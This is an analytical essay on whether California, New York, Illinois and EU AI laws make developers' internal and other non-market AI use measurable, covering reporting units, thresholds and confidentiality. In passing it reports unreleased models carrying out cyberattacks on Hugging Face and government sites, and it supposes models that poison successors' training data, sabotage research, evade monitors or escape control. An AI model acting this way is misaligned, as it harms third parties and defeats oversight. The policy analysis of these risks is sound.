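# Do AI transparency laws make internal and non-market AI use measurable?

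## What must be reported before AI use can be measured

Companies that build large AI models sell access to them, and most public discussion of AI is about those sales. The companies also use the models themselves to write code, plan experiments and produce data for the next model. Governments run AI on closed networks. Some models are free to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's help or knowledge. Laws in the United States and the European Union now require developers to disclose certain things about their most capable models. An outsider might want to learn from those disclosures what share of AI use takes place where no ordinary customer can complain or leave.

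A common argument for trusting the market applies only to AI use that has a customer, so this figure determines how much the argument covers. The argument is that a business will stop paying for a model that deletes its files or misleads its clients, so the developer loses money when the model misbehaves and has a reason to fix it. Kwon and Casper (2026) partly agree in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They write that public scrutiny makes companies at least somewhat accountable for released systems, and that companies often respond with real improvements once a problem becomes visible. The argument would cover nearly all AI use if 2% of it had no customer, but would miss a large part if the share were 40%.

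In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, so no customer could have caught the fault first. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

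A developer has its own reasons to want well-behaved models in-house. A coding agent that breaks the developer's code costs it money, and engineers drop tools that waste their time. These incentives help limit harms to the developer, but they do little about harms to third parties such as Hugging Face, or about faults that no employee notices. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised model that poisons the training data of its successors. The share therefore measures how far customer pressure reaches, but it is a poor guide to danger, since one hour of work by an agent with access to the training system may matter more than a thousand hours of proofreading.

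### Training, inference and the units of computing

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using a huge body of text and other data. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, which is what "AI use" means here. It includes a chatbot answering a question and an agent working overnight on a codebase.

Engineers usually count training compute (computing power) in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A cruder unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one hour of one AI chip's time, whatever work the chip does. The chip's speed determines how many operations it can perform in that hour. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, can in theory perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 7 × 10^18 an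 hour. Real workloads achieve less. Because other chips are faster or slower, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts mixed fleets of chips into "H100-equivalents".

Compute allocation is how a developer divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use and customers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track it under headings that include the stages of training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Outsiders have only a much coarser breakdown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products.

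The second half of that split almost certainly does not include all of OpenAI's inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data. Generating synthetic data is inference, because a trained model writes material for another model to learn from. The research half therefore includes some internal use, which is not separated from the other research spending.

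The estimate for Anthropic has the same gap. Epoch AI took press reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 revenue and a 40% gross margin, and concluded that inference cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. Because this figure is derived from the cost of sales, it should include the cost of serving customers but not the cost of model runs by Anthropic's own researchers.

### Three kinds of use without ordinary customers

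Non-market use is AI use that ordinary paying customers do not discipline. It comes in three kinds.

Internal use is a developer's running of its own models for its own work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work inside the company's private codebase, for example, and Kwon and Casper cite a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of internal code. (That is a share of code. It does not show how much inference the work took, or how that compares with what customers used.)

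It is unclear whether government use counts as non-market. When an intelligence agency runs a model on a closed network to sort intercepted messages, the people who wrote the messages are not customers and will never learn if the model misreads them. A tax office that buys chatbot subscriptions at the list price can complain and switch suppliers much as a firm can. But the officials who choose the product do not pay for it themselves, secrecy can keep other buyers from learning about one agency's bad experience, and a state has powers over its suppliers that no firm has. The formula below counts all government use as non-market. Readers who consider ordinary government purchases part of the market can remove them from the numerator, as long as they keep them in the denominator.

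The last kind is independent use of open-weight models, whose parameters others can download and run without the developer's involvement. A laboratory that runs such a model on its own machines pays the developer nothing and sends it no record of use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts these models' lag behind the leading closed models at only four months since January 2026. When a hosting firm sells access to an open-weight model, that use belongs to the market because the firm has customers. Free use of a commercial chatbot arguably belongs there too, since users who pay nothing can still complain and leave.

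### The share and its denominator

With these terms the outsider's question becomes a fraction:

non-market share of inference = (internal + government + independent open-weight inference) / (all inference)

Each use counts only once, so if a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, that counts as either government use or open-weight use, not both.

A figure for internal use alone doesn't show whether its share of total use has changed. Suppose a developer reports 2 million accelerator-hours of internal inference this quarter, up from 1 million the quarter before. If customers' use rose from 9 million hours to 18 million over the same period, the internal share stayed at 10%. If customers' use stayed at 9 million, the internal share rose from 10% to about 18%. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal with external inference for this reason, since the comparison helps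 to separate a real shift toward automated research from company growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, a pace at which every kind of use could quadruple in a year with no change in any share.

The denominator can also be too small. Complete figures from one developer would be useful, but they would show the non-market share of only that developer's inference, not the world's. Epoch AI estimates that even the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the world's inference may run on the remaining compute.

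### What outsiders can see without a rule

Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its developer publishes nothing. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources. Revenue is another. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. An analyst who guesses the average price can convert revenue into a rough volume of use. Even this estimate is unreliable, because the two companies account for sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price.

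A company's internal use of AI produces no invoices and has no outside users, so journalists and rivals have nothing to test. Information about it comes out when the company chooses to release it, when a law requires disclosure, or when something goes wrong.

Subtracting customers' use from a developer's total compute would not isolate internal use, because the remainder would combine internal inference with training and experiments. Some information about the total is available. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but that sum covers more than serving customers, as the investment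 research site Sacra notes, and is not broken down further. Only the developer can separate internal inference from training and experiments, and it probably has the records to do so. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies already track compute meticulously for cost control and planning, and think the main difficulty is sorting the work into categories.

### Five things a reporting rule must fix

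A rule that is to yield the share, or any part of it, has to settle five matters.

1. Who reports. A developer knows its internal use but not what happens to downloaded copies of its models. Cloud companies also run some developers' models on machines that the developers may not control. Epoch AI reckons that the treatment of this cloud-hosted use could move its compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%. If the rule names only developers, some inference goes missing. If it names both sides without saying who counts what, some inference appears twice.

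2. Which use counts. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition because it drops models that are also on sale, and they go by the task instead: AI research, generation of training data, evaluations, upkeep of core infrastructure. For a measure of use the task is the better guide, since one model may write code for a customer and for its own developer in the same minute. Hard cases remain. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, a grader scores them and the scores adjust the model, so the same job is inference and training at once. Two companies that file such jobs differently will report figures that nobody can compare.

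3. In what unit, and over what period. Charnock and colleagues suggest FLOP, chip-hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), averaged over the month before publication. The choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. Suppose employees use a large model while customers use a small one that needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Internal use that makes up 10% of the tokens then makes up 53% of the FLOP. The period matters too, because a company that picks its publication date also picks the month it reports on.

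4. Against what total. One of the figures that Charnock and colleagues propose is the proportion of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models rather than on others. It is a true share, with a proper denominator, but the denominator is internal inference. It could stand at 80% in a company whose internal use is tiny and in one whose internal use exceeds its sales.

5. Who may see the result. Chan and colleagues rate compute figures as highly sensitive, since they expose a company's resources and the productivity of its research, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level or normalised summaries where possible and send the rest to regulators, or to third parties bound by non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality may be the price of getting the number at all. It also means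 that a regulator can work out the share and the public cannot, unless someone publishes a total.

### Reports on risk and reports on quantity

A report on risk describes what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the developer does to prevent it. A report on quantity states how much use took place. The two can cover the same activity and share no information. A developer could assess in detail whether its coding agents might sabotage its research, and conclude that the risk is low, without stating whether the agents ran for a thousand accelerator-hours that quarter or ten million. A report that internal use made up 12% of a developer's inference from July to September would not show whether any of that use was safe.

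A regulator with limited time could reasonably put risk first, because an account of one dangerous project may be more informative than a table of chip-hours, which takes effort to compile. But judging risk often requires knowing how much a system is used. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would occur about once a century at a company that runs ten thousand tasks a year, and about once a week at one that runs fifty million.

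Laws that mention internal AI use can still leave its amount unknown, depending on what they require developers to report. The confidential summaries that California, New York and Illinois require from large developers cover risk rather than the amount of use.

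## The confidential risk summaries required by California, New York and Illinois

California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of its structure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

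All three laws require a public document for the release of a model and a confidential one for its use inside the company.

### What a release makes public

SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. Giving a single bank's security team access counts as deployment, and so does putting the model's parameters online for download. Giving an outside laboratory access doesn't count if the main purpose is to evaluate the model or help develop it. A developer's own staff are not a third party, so a model that never leaves the company never triggers a public report, however much work it does there.

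A developer must publish the report before or when it releases a model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It may put all this in a system card. Section 22757.12(c) requires nothing else, so the report can omit training compute, compute allocation and the date on which employees began using the model. Without that date, a reader cannot work out how long the developer used the model before releasing it.

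When a developer publishes the report because the law requires it, readers can infer that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, or about 14 million accelerator-hours at the theoretical peak speed of an H100 chip. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its size, OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about eight hours at peak speed, or in a day at a third of that speed. This minimum is too low to be informative about a company of that size, and it doesn't cover inference.

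Outsiders may not even be able to confirm which models pass the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a model is covered.

### The word "extensively"

SB 53 addresses internal use through the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large frontier developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. Two of the ten required topics concern internal use. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10)). It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when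 it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)).

"Extensively" is the only word in the act that makes a duty depend on the amount of internal use, and the act does not define it. Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold might concern how long or how much the model is used, how deeply it is built into other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. The provision also depends on somebody making a decision, but a model can go from a trial by three researchers to daily use across the company without anyone deciding that it should.

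A developer could fill the gap itself by promising in its framework, for example, a fresh review whenever a model passed 100,000 accelerator-hours of internal inference in a month. It would then have to count those hours, because the act obliges it to follow its own framework, and an outsider who heard of the review would know that use had passed that level. Kwon and Casper raise the possibility of a compulsory version, a rule that would apply once a system's cumulative inference compute reached a fixed limit. They expect such a limit to be harder to game than a test that depends on how a company describes its use, but concede that it may be a poor measure of risk. SB 53 requires no such limit, and a framework that promised a review before any broad internal use would probably satisfy (a)(4) without specifying any numbers.

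The act doesn't define internal use either. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's statement that the model Grok would read more than 100 million posts and videos a day to match people with content. Those people would see the selected content but would not get the model itself, so the work looks like internal use under the statute. A company could just as well argue that it is part of a product. Assuming 1,000 tokens per item, the classification would determine whether more than 100 billion tokens a day count as internal use.

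### What a summary must contain

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper call the summaries quarterly, which is true only of the default. The act does not define a reasonable schedule or require the office to approve it. One company could report every three months and another every six, and any figures they included would cover different periods.

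The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the summaries must cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer can assess all this without measuring use. For example, it could write that its coding agents have no access to the systems that train its models, that tests found no sabotage and that engineers check the agents' changes.

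Since the duty concerns "any assessment", a developer summarises the assessments it has made. The act requires a framework for assessing internal-use risk but does not set how often assessments must happen. On a literal reading, a summary could contain very little if the developer made no new assessment that quarter. Changes between reports can also go unreported. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and adds tools every day through February. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it does not have to report anything until the next summary.

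The duty applies to both released and unreleased models, which makes it better suited to measuring internal use than a rule limited to secret models would be. But it covers only models above the 10^26 training-compute threshold. Developers can use small models, each trained with far less compute, to filter training data or grade another model's answers. A developer does not have to provide a summary of that work, even if it makes up much of the developer's internal inference.

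### Where a summary goes

Developers file through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page lists two kinds of submission, which the statute treats quite differently: reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use risk.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, and may forward them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries. The act requires Cal OES to restrict the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets members of the public request government documents.

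Kwon and Casper describe forwarding more broadly than the provision they cite. In discussing the summaries, they write that the Attorney General or Cal OES may transmit "reports" to other parts of government, citing section 22757.13(e)(1). That provision covers only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees, who are the staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. Subdivision (f) exempts three kinds of document from public requests, including the internal-use assessments. Since legislators named the assessments in (f), they probably left them out of (e) deliberately.

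The broader reading is still possible, because SB 53 does not forbid Cal OES to share a summary, and an official in another agency might have a specific need to know its contents. But the office has clear authority to send an incident report to a federal evaluator, while it would have to argue that it may send a summary. The disagreement matters little for measuring use, because sharing a summary that has no usage figure would not help other agencies measure use.

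Incident reports can include some information about internal use, since Cal OES must ask on its reporting form whether an incident was associated with internal use. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model count only if someone is injured or killed. Harm counts if a catastrophic risk has come about. If a model deceives its developer, that counts if the deception subverts monitoring outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt, break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the government websites in the summer of 2026 would probably qualify only where the model had also deceived its developer.

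The annual report could therefore show, at most, what fraction of incidents involved internal use, and only if Cal OES chose to report those incidents separately. That fraction would be a poor substitute for internal use's share of inference. If 30% of incidents came from internal use, internal use might be 5% of a developer's inference and unusually hazardous, or 60% and unusually safe.

### How the assessments became confidential

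An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more of this public. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the ways legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to Cal OES. They also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

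Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided. The committee recorded Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. It noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

Outsiders lost descriptions of what internal models can do and how developers guard against those capabilities. They probably did not lose a usage figure, since nothing in the committee's list of changes suggests that the bill ever required one. A public assessment might still have included some usage figures as context for its conclusions, and journalists could have asked about them.

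California's constitution requires legislators to justify limiting public access to official documents. In section 6 of the act, they argue that publishing the incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. That reasoning fits an explanation of how an unreleased model evaded its monitors, but it is much harder to apply to a total of accelerator-hours, where the relevant concern is trade secrets.

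### New York's power to ask for more

New York replaced its original RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original text and closely aligns New York's law with California's.

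Kwon and Casper write that the New York act defines "deploy" as California does, uses "extensively" without defining it, and requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. They also find its route for forwarding reports clearer, because under section 1422(e) the New York office may pass them to other government entities, including the Attorney General.

New York does more than California to identify who must report. Large frontier developers have to file disclosure statements with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew them every two years. This gives the regulator a list of companies, though Kwon and Casper note that it does not show which systems those companies run internally. New York also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.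 A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer the act and publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to the compliance company Global Relay.

The most promising difference for measurement is in rulemaking power. SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. New York's DFS has broader power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes a clause under which the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency".

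DFS might be able to use that clause to require usage figures, because it covers more than risk assessments, treats transparency as an aim in its own right, and mentions publication as well as reports to the state. DFS could also defend the requirement on safety grounds alone, since an official who knows how often an agent misbehaves per task still needs the number of tasks to judge the risk.

A developer could object that the act is about catastrophic risk, and that a breakdown of its computing power by purpose goes well beyond the summaries legislators chose to require. Legislators rewrote the act to address a complaint about vague duties and to match California's law, which requires no such figure. The phrase "may consider" doesn't oblige DFS to act, and a federal law overriding state AI rules could remove the power altogether. On balance, requiring a confidential quarterly figure for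 internal inference, together with the total, seems a reasonable use of the clause. An order to publish each company's compute allocation would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge.

Any such rule would also have to specify which locations count. The act, as Kwon and Casper quote it, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A company might run a covered model for a few employees in Manhattan and for thousands of automated experiments in a Texas data centre. If the rule counted only the New York machines, the reported figure could be close to zero.

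### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, has the same catastrophic-risk thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

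Large frontier developers will send their internal-use summaries to Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency, IEMA-OHS, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Incident reports go to the same agency and to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a technology vendor's guide, puts the first quarterly summaries at 1 January 2028, after the act takes effect, and the state's first annual report at 1 January 2029. Illinois, like New York, also seeks to identify the companies it regulates. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, written before the Governor signed, describes disclosure statements that give a company's main contacts and places of business.

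Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The audits are annual, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, and Carahsoft says they start on 1 January 2028. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started two years later.

An auditor sees company records that the public cannot, so an outsider could learn more about usage through the audit than through anything in California or New York. How much more probably depends on the developer's framework, which the auditor checks. If the framework requires a review after 100,000 accelerator-hours of internal inference, the auditor has to examine the hours. If it requires only a review before broad internal use, the auditor can confirm that the review took place without learning how much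 use followed.

There is also a shortage of people to do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) argues that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors share rules for what counts as revenue, but nobody has settled comparable rules for what counts as internal inference. Until someone does, two careful auditors could approve figures that can't be compared.

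### The three laws against the five requirements

The table below applies the five requirements to each law. Its Illinois column relies on the law firms' finding that SB 315 closely follows the other two acts.

| Requirement | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large frontier developers; no register | Large frontier developers, which file a statement every two years | Large frontier developers, which file a statement |
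| Which use counts | Internal use of frontier models, without a definition | The same, for models with a link to New York | Internal use of frontier models |
| Unit and period | No unit; every three months or another reasonable schedule | No unit; quarterly | No unit; quarterly from 2028 |
| Total for comparison | None | None, unless DFS adds one by rule | None |
| Who sees the result | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | The DFS office, which may pass reports to other government bodies | IEMA-OHS |

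Even an official who had every summary could not calculate the share without a unit and a total. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies already track their compute closely, so these two gaps may be the easiest to fill.

All three laws require developers to submit the summaries. A cloud company that rents out another firm's frontier model is not a frontier developer unless it also trains one, so it does not have to submit a summary. This exclusion matters little for the laws' own purpose, because the cloud company's customers are not part of the developer's internal use. But a developer that had to report the total use of its models would need figures from the cloud companies that serve them.

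The laws also barely cover the rest of non-market use. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment in California, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model must publish a transparency report once, at release, but has no duty to find out what people do with the copies. Providing a frontier model to a government agency is also a deployment, because the agency is a third party, subject to an exception for conflicts with federal contracts. Neither the open-weight release nor the transfer to an agency produces a measure of use.

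### The first year in California

Developers have owed summaries to Cal OES for almost a year, and the public can see very little about what has been filed. The office's page gives filing instructions but not the number of summaries received or the names of the companies that sent them. The act doesn't require the office to publish either.

SB 53 has no register, so an outsider cannot easily tell how many summaries were due. If five companies qualified and all kept to the three-month default, Cal OES would receive about 20 a year. If two of them switched to a six-month schedule, it would receive 16, and an outsider could not tell whether summaries were missing or companies had lawfully changed their schedules.

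A penalty case would be easier to see than a filing, because only the Attorney General can bring one and must do so in court. The lack of a case would prove little, since developers might all have complied, or an official might have had no reason to notice that one hadn't.

Basic questions of implementation also remain open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, discusses which companies California should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Its writers know both government and the AI industry closely, as one now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

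### Are confidentiality and flexibility worth the cost?

Defenders of these laws have a good case for keeping the individual summaries secret. A candid account of internal risk may describe weaknesses in a developer's security or the abilities of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Kwon and Casper criticize the gaps in the laws but accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets and that leaks are a real danger. Secrecy may also make the summaries franker, because a company has reason to write less if it expects rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers to read them.

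Flexible contents are also defensible because AI changes quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers all three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues argue similarly that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence about it. If officials had designed a form in early 2025, they might well have included questions about chatbots and left out agents that run for days.

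Neither argument explains the absence of published totals. California already has a way to publish sensitive information about incidents, in an anonymised and aggregated annual report, and it could do the same for internal use. The small number of companies would make this harder, because if a total covered only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five companies, each would learn only the sum for the other four, which is much less revealing, and the state could delay publication by a year to make that sum less useful.

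The summaries are also less standardized than they need to be. SB 53's findings state that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary because developers' voluntary disclosures are inconsistent. But the act sets no format for the summaries and lets each developer change the schedule. A state could leave the description of risks open and still require one or two standard measures, such as accelerator-hours of internal inference. The description has to change as the technology does, but accelerator-hours would mean much the same thing next year as they do now.

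Under SB 53, the developer sends Cal OES a summary and keeps the underlying evaluation data, and the act gives Cal OES no specific power to demand that data. The claim that the approach lets governments verify what companies report is therefore weaker for the summaries than for other parts of the law. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a law that trusts companies and empowers public bodies to check them. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in it, and their view is more convincing for internal use. They suggest requiring developers to provide the data and details of their methods, and note that regulators already examine confidential records in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals.

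Pressure for a stronger law has grown during 2026, some of it from developers. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, continuing independent oversight and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The recommendations, which are not yet law, also call for transparency into automated AI research and for authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce a cap on how much research a developer hands to its models, officials would first have to decide how to measure it.

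## How the EU rules treat models kept in-house

The European Union's AI Act probably covers a highly capable model that only its developer uses, if the developer uses it inside the EU and has built it into a working tool such as a coding agent. Even then, the EU rules would not produce a figure for internal use, because the documents they call for describe use in words and nearly all their numbers concern training.

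Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the legal arguments for and against the Act covering models kept in-house and calls the question open. The question became more pressing after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house.

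The Act places its duties for models on the provider, usually the developer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it covers more of the smaller models that developers use internally.

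### "Placing on the market" and "putting into service"

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a model together with the software that lets it receive information and act on it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

The AI Act is easier to apply to in-house systems than to in-house models. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A developer that gives an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin seems to do that. Article 2(1)(b) leads to the same result because it covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority.

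But this brings few duties. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and running an ordinary coding agent is not one of them. The duties to document a model and manage its systemic risk come from the rules for models, so they can help outsiders learn about internal use only if the model itself is in scope.

Pistillo considers a broad reading of the Act, under which a developer that supplies a model to its own staff has placed it on the market. In ordinary speech, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market. The Act, however, defines making a model available as supplying it for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. The Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and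 an EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity.

Pistillo concedes that the broad reading would erase most of the difference between the two phrases. Legislators used both phrases for systems but only one for models, which suggests that they saw a difference. The broad reading is therefore a weak basis for covering models kept in-house.

### How Recital 97 brings models in

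Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, is a better basis for covering in-house models. It says that a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The model inside the Dublin coding agent would then be covered.

Most internal use probably involves an AI system, since a model has to be connected to files, tools and other software before it can do much work. The European Commission says in its published answers on the Act that an AI agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has an interface. A batch job that runs text through a bare model to grade training data is harder to classify. The developer could argue that no system exists, and such jobs might account for a large part of its internal inference.

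Recital 97 also makes an exception to the duties for models, which should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads the two sentences together to mean that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

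For smaller models, the exception depends on how the model is used. The Act would probably cover a small model that writes code for a product on sale, but not one that sorts a company's meeting notes. Grok's use in reading posts to choose what people see is hard to classify under California's law, but the EU Act would cover it because the work is essential to a service and may affect users' rights.

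The main weakness of this route is that it relies on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo uses that principle against a different recital, which seems to widen the exemption for research. A developer could use the same principle against Recital 97, arguing that Article 2 gives a single trigger for models and a recital cannot add another.

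The reply is that Recital 97 explains the existing trigger and does not create a new one. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on narrow, less capable models but exempt those built on the most powerful ones. The Commission's guidelines also adopt the recital's rule. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores the rule risks a dispute with its regulator.

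Pistillo's analysis, last revised in May 2026, and the guidelines both predate the consolidated text of the Act dated 27 July 2026, so a lawyer would need to check their quotations against that text. In September, Andrš linked to the July text but still treated coverage as open to argument, which suggests that the July text did not settle the question.

### The exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems that a developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that a laboratory uses internally for research and for writing product code does not qualify, because it has more than one purpose and its developer did not build it specifically for science. Recital 25 confirms that systems outside this exclusion remain subject to the Act when people use them for research.

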